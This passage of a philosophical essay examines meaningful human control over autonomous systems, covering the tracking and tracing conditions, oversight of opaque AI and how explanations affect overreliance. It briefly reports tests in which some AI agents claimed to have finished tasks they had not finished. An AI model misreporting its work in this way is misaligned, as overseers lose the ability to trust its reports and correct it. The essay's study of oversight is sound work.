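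Matthias then imagines a rover on Mars that learns which ground it can cross. After each stretch it stores an image of the terrain with an estimate of how easy the crossing was, and it steers by comparing new images with old ones. One day it drives into a hole, although the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the rover relied on data it gathered after landing. In another example, a robot pet discovers that galloping saves battery power and runs into a small child.

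Matthias argues that these machines cannot simply be built better. A neural network contains no list of what it has learned, so its makers can only test it and watch what it does. Some machines also keep learning by trial and error while in use, so errors are part of how they work. Supervision fails when the machine has more information than its operator, or when it handles too many variables too quickly, like the controller of sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower. When a program diagnoses lung cancer because no pathologist is available, checking every result would require the missing pathologist. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines and therefore faces a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs but it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

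The argument is convincing for a single unforeseeable error, but less so for the decision to use the machine. A hospital manager who installs the cancer program can't know which healthy patients it will wrongly flag, but she can know roughly how many. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they don't rule out errors. But people are often held responsible for known risks. A bus company whose brakes fail once in ten thousand stops is responsible for those failures, even though it couldn't predict at which stops they would happen. The responsibility gap exists mainly where nobody could have foreseen even the kind of error that occurred.

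### Guidance control, extended to machines

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, wanted designers to prevent such gaps from opening. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. A person is morally responsible for an action only if she has "guidance control" over it, a notion they take from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza.
2. Guidance control requires that the process leading to the action responds to reasons, and that the process is the person's own.
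3. This process can extend beyond her brain to include tools and machines.
4. So a person who acts through an autonomous system controls what it does only if the whole process, machine included, responds to human reasons and belongs to someone in the relevant sense.

Someone with agoraphobia may see a stranger in trouble in the street, know that he ought to help and still be unable to leave the house. His decisions do not respond to reasons he accepts. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well, but the process by which she decides is not her own. A person owns that process when she sees, on good evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for the effects. If she settles an important matter by tossing a coin, she is still responsible for the result.

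The theory is compatibilist, meaning it holds that people can be responsible for their choices even if those choices have causes, like everything else in nature. If responsibility required a human power outside the causal order, handing any decision to a machine would immediately end human responsibility for it.

The last step is the weakest, because Fischer and Ravizza were concerned with one person and one mind, whereas a car's behaviour comes from a process that engineers built, a company tuned and a driver switched on. It is hard to call all of that the driver's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deal with this by turning the two parts of guidance control into two conditions, tracking and tracing, that different people can satisfy.

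### Tracking

A system tracks reasons if it would behave differently were those reasons different. The test comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if her belief would have changed had the facts been otherwise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a tennis fan who leaves a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal to make coffee. While he is away, rain stops play and the broadcaster shows the previous year's final, which Federer won. The fan comes back, sees Federer about to win, switches off and concludes that Federer is champion. Federer later does win this year's final. The fan's belief is true and well grounded, but he does not know that Federer is champion, because he would have believed the same if Federer had lost.

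They apply this test twice to someone who acts through a machine. First, her beliefs must follow the facts, so the system must lead her to believe there are children at the target if, and only if, there are. Second, the machine's behaviour must follow human reasons, so that if the reason for an attack disappears, the attack does not happen. A classifier that separates wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background fails the test however well it scores, because it would label a husky in the snow a wolf.

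Nothing tracks perfectly, so each use needs a reasonable threshold. Designers can improve tracking without changing the machine, for instance by giving automated vehicles separate lanes. What people know can also affect whether an instrument tracks anything for them. A fuel gauge that always reads ten per cent high tracks the fuel for a crew that knows about the bias, but misleads a new crew that doesn't know about it. The definition itself requires responsiveness that people can demonstrate and verify, so this condition is partly epistemic, although it seems to concern only the machine.

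The condition requires the system to follow human reasons but does not specify whose. A self-driving car should follow the traffic rules that public authorities made, even if its owner interprets them more loosely. The reasons also don't have to be good. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, then on this account she controls the weapon, which is why she is to blame.

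### Tracing

A drunk driver may be unable to control her car when it crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink knowing she would drive. Her responsibility traces back to that informed choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to systems that involve many people. At least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy the system must understand what it can do and the possible effects of using it. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

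The same person must have both kinds of understanding at the same time. A weapon's programmers might know its limits well but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility for its use but overestimate what it can do. Nobody then satisfies the condition, even though everyone means well and the two groups together have all the required understanding.

The condition goes further than existing military procedure but does not require a person to be involved at the moment of attack. Peter Asaro wants a human operator to decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Roorda thinks NATO's targeting procedures are enough, even with nobody involved at that moment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but they doubt that commanders can do what the procedures would ask of them. They cite former war crimes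 prosecutor Dan Saxon's list of what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, the robustness of its software against tampering, and the training of the people monitoring it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition is looser in one respect, because it requires only that someone "is in the position to understand". Like the Geneva chair's "can be understood", this wording covers an officer who could have read the manual but never did. But they also say that tracing needs people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes, and an officer who hasn't read the manual isn't able to do that. Requiring actual understanding therefore fits their purpose better.

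### A driver who misjudged her car

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that can usually complete a whole trip by itself. The manufacturer advertises this ability. The driver must stay alert and take over when the car sounds an alarm, but she doesn't have to hold the wheel, and the car doesn't check whether she is paying attention.

Suppose a driver has made forty trips in this car without having to intervene, and has concluded that it will notice anything she would. On a bright evening, a white lorry crosses the road ahead. The software classifies the lorry as sky, as happened in a fatal crash in 2016, and drives on while the driver looks at her phone.

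The relevant reasons here are the rules of the road and the driver's own wish to get home unhurt. The car continues when the road is empty, as it should, but fails to brake when a lorry is in the way. If it regularly misses pale vehicles against a bright sky, it does not track those reasons in that light, however well it performs elsewhere. The driver's beliefs do not track the facts either. The alarm sounds only if the car detects a problem, so it stays silent both when the road is clear and when the car has missed something. Like the tennis fan, she would have believed that all was well in either case.

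She probably knows that people hold drivers responsible for crashes, but she does not understand what the car can do. The engineers may know about the fault and assume that an attentive driver will make up for it. If so, they are like the programmers who left responsibility to the commanders, and the tracing condition fails.

The tracing condition can be met even when the tracking condition is not. Suppose the driver had read and understood a clear warning about pale vehicles but looked at her phone anyway. The car would track human reasons no better than before, but the crash would trace back to her, as it does to the drunk driver. Now suppose that she saw no warning, but that one engineer at the company knew about the fault and accepted that he would have to answer for it. The tracing condition, read literally, would still be met, even though the engineer was asleep in another country when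 the lorry appeared.

### Whose understanding counts

The example of the sleeping engineer shows that "at least one person" is a weak requirement. A manufacturer with ten thousand employees could meet it by finding one conscientious expert, while every driver remained as ignorant as before. The engineer could have recalled the cars or published a warning, so his understanding gives him control over whether the cars are on the road, but not over this car on this evening.

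Requiring everything of the operator would also be unreasonable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss airliners that automatically steer away from each other when they come dangerously close. A pilot can override the system but normally defers to it, because he has only a split second. Before flying, he should check whether the aircraft will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency, and its designers should make this check possible. He relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for this, and if one of them failed in a way he could not have discovered, responsibility traces back to that person.

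Requiring one person to have all the necessary understanding seems too strict. The case of the programmers and the commanders appears to support this requirement, but the problem there is that the commanders hold a false belief that the programmers could have corrected. Suppose the programmers had told the commander never to use the weapon near buses, and she obeyed without knowing the technical reason. No single person would know everything relevant, yet the weapon would seem to be under far better control than in the original case. A more plausible condition is that each person who makes a decision has the knowledge it requires and accepts the decision as her own.

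### Four properties for engineers

Designers cannot do much with a requirement for "proper moral understanding" until someone says what to build. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, thirteen researchers at Delft University of Technology who included van den Hoven, derived four properties from the two conditions:

1. The system has an explicit domain of morally loaded situations within which it ought to operate, and the AI stays inside it.
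2. The people and the AI have appropriate and mutually compatible representations.
3. The responsibility that others assign to a person is in proportion to her ability and authority to control the system.
4. Explicit links connect what the AI does with the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The domain in the first property extends an idea from the car industry, where engineers specify the roads, weather and traffic in which a driving system can work. The Delft group also asks where a system ought to work. For example, a hammer can serve as a weapon, but that is not an acceptable use.

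The car with the inattentive driver does badly on the other properties. She misunderstands the car, and it has no model of her because it does not monitor whether she is awake. She is held responsible as if she could take over at any moment, though forty trips have taught her that she would never need to. Nobody who knows about the software's weakness is connected to how it responds to the lorry.

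The group's other example shows that control can be difficult even when there is plenty of time to decide. An employer uses software to score recorded job interviews by facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice. The employer sets the pass mark and has days to consider each applicant, but gets no explanation of the scores. The software's makers trained it on the interviews and annual reviews of current staff, and more time would not help the employer tell whether it measures creativity or only resemblance to those staff.

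These properties came from structured brainstorming rather than trials, so they are design proposals, not measured causes of control. The third can also be satisfied in a way that was surely not intended. If a person's responsibility exceeds her ability, a company could restore the proportion by giving her better controls, but it could also do so by no longer holding her responsible, which would leave the road as dangerous as before.

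### The reasons people have and the reasons they ought to have

A motorist late for work may want his car to speed past a school. If the car obeyed him, it would be responding to a human reason, but not the right one. Philosophers distinguish motivating reasons, which are the considerations a person takes herself to be acting on, from normative reasons, which count for or against an action whether or not they move anyone. The children's safety is a normative reason to slow down, even if the motorist ignores it.

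*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) set out to resolve an ambiguity in the Delft account. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), Veluwenkamp argues that a system has to track normative reasons, because one that follows only what its user happens to want is not under control in any substantial sense. He also saw a difficulty with this, because some normative reasons may apply to everyone equally. On a simple consequentialist view, for example, everyone has a reason to do whatever makes the world better. A system that tracks such reasons does not track any particular person's reasons, so we can't tell from its behaviour who is responsible for it.

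Baum and colleagues reply that the reasons come with people's roles. Their example is a software agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for the head of a research group. She has reasons to make time for students because she is their supervisor, and reasons to keep manuscripts confidential because she belongs to an institution. These reasons bind her even when she forgets them, and they are still hers. Baum and colleagues accept that this works only where somebody has an identifiable role.

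The reply deals with responsibility in such cases, but the normative reading has another problem. When the commander deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon does what she wants but does not follow the reasons she ought to have acted on. If tracking means following normative reasons, the weapon was not under meaningful human control, yet she is plainly responsible. The original account avoids this odd result by counting her bad reasons. It may be better to treat whether a system follows the people in charge of it as a question about control, and whether it follows the reasons they should have had as a question about whether they are using it well.

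### A system wiser than its overseers

Tracking and tracing usually fail together, as they did in the car, but a system could also satisfy tracking fully and fail tracing entirely. Imagine a system that manages a region's reservoirs. The residents want drinking water, cheap power and no floods, and for ten years the system has delivered all three better than any team of engineers ever did. When the residents vote to protect a wetland, the system adjusts its water releases accordingly. But nobody can say why a certain gate opens on a certain night, or what the system would do in a drought worse than any on record.

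A system can track human reasons very well without anyone understanding it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that such systems are not under meaningful human control, "no matter how intelligent and reason-responsive they may be". They compare these systems to people acting under brainwashing, who respond to somebody else's reasons rather than their own.

The comparison with brainwashing does not fit the reservoirs. Brainwashing is wrong because the reasons come from someone else, whereas this system follows the residents' own reasons, including ones they have only just adopted. The residents are more like the patient of an excellent surgeon, and we do not normally say that such a patient has been manipulated.

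The link between control and responsibility supports the verdict better. The tracing condition comes from Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition, which identifies the actions a person must answer for. If meaningful control is by definition the kind that makes people responsible, and responsibility requires understanding, then a system nobody understands is not under meaningful control. This argument is valid, but it mainly shows that blaming anyone for an unforeseeable flood would be unfair, not that the residents have less influence over their water than before.

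Even the claim about responsibility can be disputed. Baum and colleagues argue that the head of the research group must answer for what her agent does even if she could not have foreseen it. If the agent turns down a series of meetings, each for a sensible reason, and most of the people it turns away over a week are students seeking supervision, the students are entitled to an explanation. According to the philosopher Shoemaker, a person is answerable only if she had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what she did, and nobody has that opportunity when a harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues, following Kiener, reply that she had an opportunity beforehand, when she could take precautions against harms of that type. What they call strict moral answerability obliges her to explain and justify what happened, but she is to blame only if she has neither a justification nor an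 excuse.

This view keeps the knowledge requirement for blame but drops it for answerability, whereas Matthias treated the two together. The students do seem to deserve an answer. But if the reservoir authority is answerable in this way, it has filled the responsibility gap without learning anything about its reservoirs. Its officials can report what precautions they took and still be unable to say whether the gates will open correctly tomorrow. The original problem remains, so the verdict must also be about control if it is to explain what is wrong.

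Ignorance of the machinery cannot be the whole explanation. Most people control the temperature of their homes without knowing how a boiler works, because they would notice if the radiators went cold. The residents would likewise notice a flood or a dry tap, so they have some control over those outcomes. But they would not notice every failure. If the system began to run the reservoirs down slightly each year in a way that would ruin the region in thirty years, the monthly figures might look just as good. The residents would go on believing that the system served them, just as the tennis fan would have gone on believing in Federer. The system may track their reasons, but they do not know that it does. By the paper's definition, which requires tracking that people can verify, the system then also fails the tracking condition.

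Ratti's *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) gives some support to reading the tracing condition as a claim about control. It adapts the tracking and tracing conditions to scientific research, where the main concern is error rather than blame. A method tracks if it conforms to the standards of its discipline, and it is traceable if at least one scientist can explain by those standards how it reached its result. A program that detects cancer from irrelevant marks on the images fails to track. Tracing becomes hard when a program constructs its own variables from brain scans instead of using ones a psychiatrist chose, such as the thickness of the cortex. The tracing condition has a purpose even if nobody is punished, because scientists who can follow a method are more likely to notice when it is wrong.

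Ratti also holds that control comes in degrees and increases as the two conditions are more fully met. On his view, the residents have some control over their reservoirs, and more than they would have over a system that ignored their votes. This is more believable than saying they have no control. It also undermines the 2018 paper's stronger claim that no system can be morally or socially good without meaningful human control. If the reservoirs save lives every year, their opacity is a serious risk to weigh against those lives, but it seems wrong to conclude from the opacity alone that the system cannot be good.

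One response is to keep people in charge of the decisions that matter most. In *Human-controllable AI*, a review of the field, Liu and Xu (2025) would let AI act alone in low-risk tasks, require supervision in moderate-risk ones, and use it only as a support tool in high-risk ones. They also require that people understand how the system decides. For the reservoirs, a human would then approve each gate opening. But formal authority doesn't give her the understanding she needs to judge the system's proposals. If she can't tell a good proposal from a bad one, she will either approve them all or sometimes replace a better decision with a worse one.

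Baum and colleagues try to meet the requirement for understanding before and after the agent acts. The head of the research group sets out in advance what her agent is for, what it may not do, which considerations should guide it and when it must refer a matter to her. Afterwards she reads the record of what it did and revises her instructions. She need not follow every step, but she must be able to tell from the record when something has gone wrong. A record of a million justifications that no human can read would not be enough, and neither would unreliable reports. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which some working agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished.

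This could work well against speed and volume. The head of the group knows what good supervision of students looks like, so a list of the week's refusals is enough to show her the problem. It would help much less with the reservoirs, because an engineer who reads that the system emptied a basin in a dry April may not be able to tell whether that was a blunder or foresight, like the club player who watches a chess program give up its queen. Baum and colleagues say that people should put off using a high-risk system if they cannot meet these requirements for it. The rule is reasonable when failures would be grave and hard to notice, but for the reservoirs it would mean going back to engineers under whom more towns flooded.

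## Understanding the system

Most lists of criteria for human control require the person in charge to understand the system, but they rarely specify what she has to understand. In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, for example, Kwik uses one heading, "ignorance of the system", both for an operator who doesn't know how a weapon reaches its decisions and for one who doesn't understand well enough what it can do. An operator who spent a week on a test range might learn what the weapon can do, but she would not learn how it reaches its decisions.

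A person might know how the system works internally: what it senses, what it computes, and why a given input leads to a given output. She might know how it behaves across conditions, for instance that it finds 90% of tanks by day but 40% in fog. Or she might know what effects it will have if she switches it on in a particular valley on a particular afternoon.

A person can understand a system's mechanism and behaviour completely and still know little about its effects. A landmine, for example, has a simple mechanism, little more than a plate, a spring and a detonator, and it explodes when enough weight presses on the plate. The soldier who buries it can understand all of this without knowing whether it will kill an enemy next week or a farmer in ten years.

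Humanitarian law is mostly concerned with a system's effects, which a person predicts from how the system behaves and what is around it. Writers disagree about whether she also needs to know something about how the system works internally to make these predictions.

### A rifle, a dog and an oracle

A soldier can control a rifle without knowing ballistics. In severe cold the powder burns more slowly and his shots fall low, but he sees where they land and aims higher. The British training card *What does “Meaningful Human Control” mean?*, written for defence scientists, explains why this may be enough. It uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's definition, on which A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of its normal states A wants, and adds Deane Baker's point that A has to know how to do so. If a device has an unlabelled off switch, for example, only someone who knows what the switch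 does controls the device, but that person doesn't need to know the wiring.

The rifle is an easy case because it fires only when the soldier pulls the trigger, and he soon sees the result. A trained dog is harder because it acts on its own. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) compares opaque military AI to a combat dog, whose handler cannot look into its mind but can usually tell what it is about to do. An animal psychologist may understand what drives dogs in general far better than the handler does and still be worse at predicting this one. Wood says he can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, one of which means that the dog has found food and wants to reach it before he does. He could tell a stranger that this kind is faster and more frantic, but the stranger would not know how the dog normally sniffs.

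The comparison is a good argument that familiarity can replace theory, but a dog helps its handler in ways that a machine may not. A frightened dog usually looks frightened before it bites, whereas an image classifier can attach a wrong label with the same high confidence as a right one. People have also lived with dogs for thousands of years and know hunger and fear themselves, so they can imagine most of the mistakes a dog will make. Under the training card, a police-dog handler is responsible if a change in the surroundings that upset the dog was entirely predictable, a standard she can meet because she knows what upsets dogs.

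Suppose a commander can ask an oracle whether there are any civilians in a building. Its answer is always right, but it never gives a reason, and nobody knows how it works. If the commander knows that it is always right, her ignorance of how it works doesn't seem to reduce her control. Unlike the person who presses a button when a bulb lights up, she knows what the signal means, and she still decides for herself whether to attack. She has more control over whom she kills than most commanders have ever had.

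Suppose instead that the oracle gives verdicts, not facts. It answers only "attack" or "do not attack", and is always right about that too. A commander who obeys it no longer weighs anything herself, and she can't tell a dead man's family why he had to die. This could also matter in law, because the only explanation she could offer is the oracle's record of being right. According to the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box*, the legality of what a state does in war often depends on whether the explanation it offers is true.

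The larger difficulty is how she could know that the oracle is always right. Although a philosopher can stipulate this, a commander can judge it only from experience. Even after a thousand correct answers, she can't tell whether it will be right about the next building. That depends on whether the building resembles the earlier ones in the respects that matter to the oracle's method, and she doesn't know what those are.

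### When past behaviour stops being a guide

The main argument for requiring a person to know how a system works internally is that she otherwise can't tell when its record has stopped applying. It is reasonable to expect a system to go on behaving as it has while nothing relevant to it has changed, but what is relevant depends on how the system works. In the old story about tanks, the network responded to the cloud cover, which none of its users would have thought to check. Someone who knows only the record will be just as confident in it after it has stopped applying. Article 36 made a similar argument in a podcast, saying that without sufficient understanding of a system "we will lose predictability".

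Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives two examples. If tests show that a targeting camera may mistake trees for civilians, soldiers can watch for that error. But if an infrared sensor mistakes the heat from a cluster of radiators for people, and no test revealed this, soldiers have no reason to doubt the sensor until the shooting is over. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, worries about sending a reconnaissance system that works well in Ukraine to a desert. She also cites Jon Lindsay's observation that enemies have an incentive to move a conflict in directions the AI wasn't trained for.

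Random testing does not solve this because, as the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) in the United States points out, testers can't draw a fair sample of situations if they don't know how often each will occur in use. IDA holds that engineers could in principle diagnose a system's perception and reasoning directly, but they would need new instruments.

The standard reply is that doctors manage without such knowledge. They gave aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and scientists still only partly understand how general anaesthetics make people unconscious. A doctor who knows a drug's dose, its side effects and which patients should avoid it seems to have it under control. Wood similarly holds that soldiers can use a simple autonomous weapon ethically and lawfully without being able to repair or design it, if they know when it will and won't function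 correctly and act on that knowledge.

This is a good reply, but doctors learn about drugs in conditions that soldiers rarely have. The same molecule enters millions of fairly similar bodies, and doctors report what happens. Even so, it took until the 1980s to link aspirin, given to children with flu or chickenpox, to a rare and often fatal illness. Doctors learned about this danger by observing sick children rather than from the drug's chemistry, so they found it only after people had come to harm. Soldiers also face a problem that doctors don't, because an enemy searches for a weapon's weaknesses.

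A tester can often find out what a system responds to without looking inside it, by changing one thing at a time, for instance by photographing the tanks again in sunshine. Knowing the mechanism also does not reveal every limit, since drugs designed around a well-understood mechanism still fail in trials. To control a system, a person needs to know where its good behaviour ends. Inspecting the inside is one way to find out, and sometimes the only way to anticipate a failure that nobody has seen yet. But the commander need not inspect it herself, as long as somebody does and tells her the result.

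Marijan makes the more modest demand that people working with a system should know the basis of its reported accuracy rate. Suppose a manufacturer measured 95 per cent accuracy on clear days over farmland. An officer in a smoke-filled city can learn very little from that figure about how accurate the system will be there. She can recognise this without knowing anything about neural networks, provided someone has told her the test conditions.

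### Predictability and explainability

Official documents usually call these two kinds of understanding predictability and explainability, the words that delegates in Geneva disputed. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do. The definition covers wrong outcomes as well as right ones. A rifle that always shoots ten centimetres to the left is highly predictable, and a soldier who knows about the fault can still hit his target.

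In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a UNIDIR study, Holland Michel (2020) distinguishes technical from operational predictability. A system is technically predictable to the extent that it performs as one would expect from its testing or training. It is operationally predictable to the extent that its users can anticipate what it will do on a mission. His example is a drone that maps a network of tunnels by itself. The drone may be technically predictable and exceptionally reliable, but its users can't know which way it will turn because they don't know what it will find.

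Wood objects that the same is true of human soldiers sent into the tunnels, and even of a simple program with one fixed response to every input. He asks instead whether people can say what the system would do given various inputs. That test seems right for a drone that only draws maps. But the person who launches an armed drone has to judge the harm it is likely to cause. She may know that it would fire at anyone carrying a rifle without knowing whether the tunnels contain soldiers or villagers guarding their families.

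Some older air defences avoid most of this problem. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a paper by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives three reasons. The user knows roughly where the system will apply force. The user is also in the same place as the system, so they can notice changes and adapt or deactivate it. And the targets have simple profiles, such as projectiles in the sky, so the user is more likely to understand what might trigger the weapon. With these systems, operational predictability requires little more than technical predictability.

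Explainability concerns why a system does what it does. Marijan describes it as a technical understanding of how a system works and reaches its decisions, clear enough to follow without covering every calculation. The US National Academies, which she cites, treat it as backward-looking and contrast it with "display transparency", which shows an operator what the system is currently doing. Holland Michel prefers "understandability" because it also takes account of what the particular person can understand.

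A system can be predictable or explainable without being both. A machine that reads handwritten postcodes may misread the same small share of them every month, so the post office can plan its staffing around the errors even though nobody can explain why the machine read a particular 7 as a 1. If a guard robot chooses its route each night by a random draw, people can use its log to explain every turn the next morning, but nobody could have predicted the route.

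An explanation can also be misleading. In an example Wood takes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a program highlighted the parts of a photograph that supported the label "Siberian husky", then highlighted nearly the same parts as support for "transverse flute". Another common method is to fit a simpler model to an opaque one's outputs and explain the simpler model instead. Marijan reports that critics call the result "ersatz understanding". The simpler model may agree with the original in every case engineers have checked but differ in the unusual case for which the user needed an explanation.

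Wood concludes that explanations are mainly for designers and troubleshooters, since nobody would be there to read them during an unsupervised mission. Marijan partly agrees, but points out that investigators need some explainability afterwards to establish whether the system malfunctioned or a person was at fault. She also quotes an Israeli colonel who was sometimes satisfied with "traceability, not explainability". He wanted to understand and monitor the critical parts of the process without knowing what every artificial neuron did. This is sensible, but it doesn't explain how he would know which parts were critical.

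The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) raises the legal question of whether a process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. An opaque process that reliably tells soldiers from civilians would qualify if "discriminating" describes results, but it might not if the word requires a judgement made for reasons.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

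Engineers often provide explanations in the hope that people will notice when a system is wrong. For this to work, an explanation has to make people more doubtful of wrong answers than of right ones. An explanation that makes people accept both more readily makes the system more persuasive without helping them notice its errors.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports mixed results up to 2023 from research on interpretability and explanations. In 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that a more interpretable system could make people overconfident. Also in 2021, Buçinca and colleagues reduced overreliance (accepting wrong advice) by making people engage with an explanation before they decided. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations helped when they revealed where and why the AI might fail. The way information is presented also matters. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites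 earlier work in which people were doubly misled when pictures and text were both wrong, but were more likely to question the AI when the two conflicted.

Expertise does not necessarily protect people from being misled by a biased AI, even when its advice comes with explanations. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased AI that came with explanations, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias. The explanations may not have caused the fall, because biased advice would have misled some clinicians anyway, but they failed to prevent it.

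A more recent experiment tested explanations written to prevent overreliance. People judged factual claims with help from an AI fact-checker that gave no explanation, a justification of its verdict, or an account of why it was uncertain. *Show me the evidence* (2026) sets out the hypothesis that explaining the uncertainty would be more useful than justifying the verdict and would reduce overreliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, found no detectable difference in overreliance between the three conditions (F(2, 205) = 1.186, p = .307). The degrees of freedom imply about 208 participants.

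The participants nevertheless rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than none, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.50 for uncertainty and 0.46 for the verdict). They also reported using the explanations more when the AI was right (55.5 per cent) than when it was wrong (48.1 per cent), though someone looking for mistakes would want the reverse. One participant said that reading the explanations sometimes revealed errors in the AI's logic. An experiment with 208 people could have missed a small benefit, but the results give good reason not to rely on users' reports that an explanation helped them.

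*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people switched from their own answer to the AI's. People with no experience of AI who saw a written explanation switched 76.7 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 73.3 per cent when it was wrong, so the explanation seems to have persuaded them almost regardless of whether the answer was correct. Among people with experience, the figures were 51.1 and 36.9 per cent, so they were harder to persuade and better at telling good advice from bad.

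This comparison is descriptive and was not part of the study's statistical model. People who have used AI may also differ from others in many ways. Still, the comparison fits Wood's story about the dog. Someone who already knows how a system usually behaves can better judge the explanations it produces.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *AI, Take the Wheel* studied people who answered questions together with an AI, and found that explanations citing specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12 per cent. This is probably because people can check such evidence without knowing how the AI works. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* similarly concludes that helping people verify an answer is more reliable than explaining it. Verification could help an officer who can look at the photograph a targeting program relied on, but not an officer who has no photograph or no time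 to look at one.

Making people generally suspicious of an AI is not a solution either. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), participants predicting house prices could follow an AI or make their own estimate, and they tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. An explanation that only discouraged them from following the AI would have reduced overreliance but made their predictions worse.

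How often people follow an AI is also an indirect measure of their understanding. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) plants errors in an AI's displayed reasoning, asks people to pick the step where each error occurs, and separately asks how far they would rely on the reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) also measures error detection separately from agreement with the verdict and trust in the model. Measuring error detection separately is a better test of understanding, because someone who rejects a faulty answer without being able to find the fault may simply have been cautious or lucky.

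### What Tesla drivers believe about their cars

Most users learn about a system from daily experience, not from explanations. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) analysed 99 of 103 interviews with people who were testing Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, which despite its name only assists the driver. They searched the transcripts for places where a driver mentioned a manoeuvre and then, within about twenty words, safety or trust. They judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted and treated this as a measure of the philosophers' tracking condition. The table shows the sum of their counts for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane.

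| What the driver expressed | The car did what the driver wanted | The car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe | 41 | 13 |
| Feeling unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

Whenever drivers felt unsafe, the car had failed to do what they wanted. But this was also true in 13 of the 54 cases where drivers felt safe. Some of these drivers felt safe because they could take over. One almost always kept a foot on the accelerator in case the car braked suddenly. Others assumed that the car knew better. One said the car would announce that it was changing to a faster lane that didn't look faster, and ten seconds later the lane was faster. This had happened so often that the driver thought it could not be coincidence.

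The car has become a little like the oracle for that driver. The inference may well be sound for motorway lanes, but it is no evidence of whether the car will recognise a white lorry against a bright sky.

The table probably makes the drivers' judgement look better than it is, because they could report only the failures they noticed. A driver whose car overlooked a cyclist may have remembered an uneventful trip if the cyclist happened to turn off in time. The table also counts remarks rather than drivers. The drivers were volunteers recruited through social media, and they may have liked the software more than most people would. The study is good evidence of how users come to trust a system, but weaker evidence that their trust is accurate.

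### Understanding a system that outstrips its overseer

Speed affects this condition least, because people can learn how a system behaves before they use it. A sailor who knows what triggers the ship's gun knows it whether the gun fires in one second or sixty. At high speed, he loses only the explanations given during the engagement, because he has no time to read them.

When a system makes too many decisions to check, understanding the overall pattern is more useful than understanding the reasons for each one. An officer who receives 720 proposals in a shift cannot study the reasoning behind them all. But she can know that the program is wrong about one proposal in twenty and that most of its errors involve vans. She then knows to spend her time on the proposals involving vans, although she still doesn't know which of them are mistakes.

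When a system is much more competent than the person controlling it, that person may be able to predict the outcome but not the behaviour that leads to it. A club player cannot predict the moves of a chess program far stronger than she is, or she could play as well as the program. Yet she can predict with near certainty that it will win. That may be all she needs to know in chess, but in war the moves matter too, because a plan that leads to a foreseeable victory may kill civilians in a way nobody foresaw.

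People can know how an opaque system behaves without knowing how it works inside. The examples of the rifle, the dog and aspirin suggest that this is enough when conditions stay close to those in which people have observed the system, and when errors show up quickly and do little harm. It also helps if few mistakes are possible. Wood accepts opaque AI pilots in dogfights between jets partly because a targeting mistake is far less likely there. In a town, the system will keep encountering things that nobody tested, and without some knowledge of how it works inside, its users can't tell which of them will cause a failure.

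A capacity to change is worse, because it makes knowledge of a system's behaviour out of date. A dog changes slowly and in its handler's company, whereas a software update can alter every copy of a weapon overnight. Wood's case for relying on a handler's familiarity explicitly excludes systems that learn in the field. Marijan calls for a new evaluation after every update. An engineer may be able to identify what has changed in a transparent system and tell operators which of their expectations still hold. If the system is also opaque, nobody can do this, so operators have to relearn its behaviour from the beginning or keep using the version they know.

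## Awareness of the situation

An operator may relearn everything about an updated weapon and still not know who is in the street where she is about to use it. She would then lack situation awareness, a term from military aviation. The engineer Mica Endsley divides it into three levels in her chapter of the conference volume *Situational Awareness in Complex Systems* (Gilson, Garland and Koonce, 1994). A person perceives the relevant things around her, comprehends what they mean for her goals, and projects what they will do in the near future.

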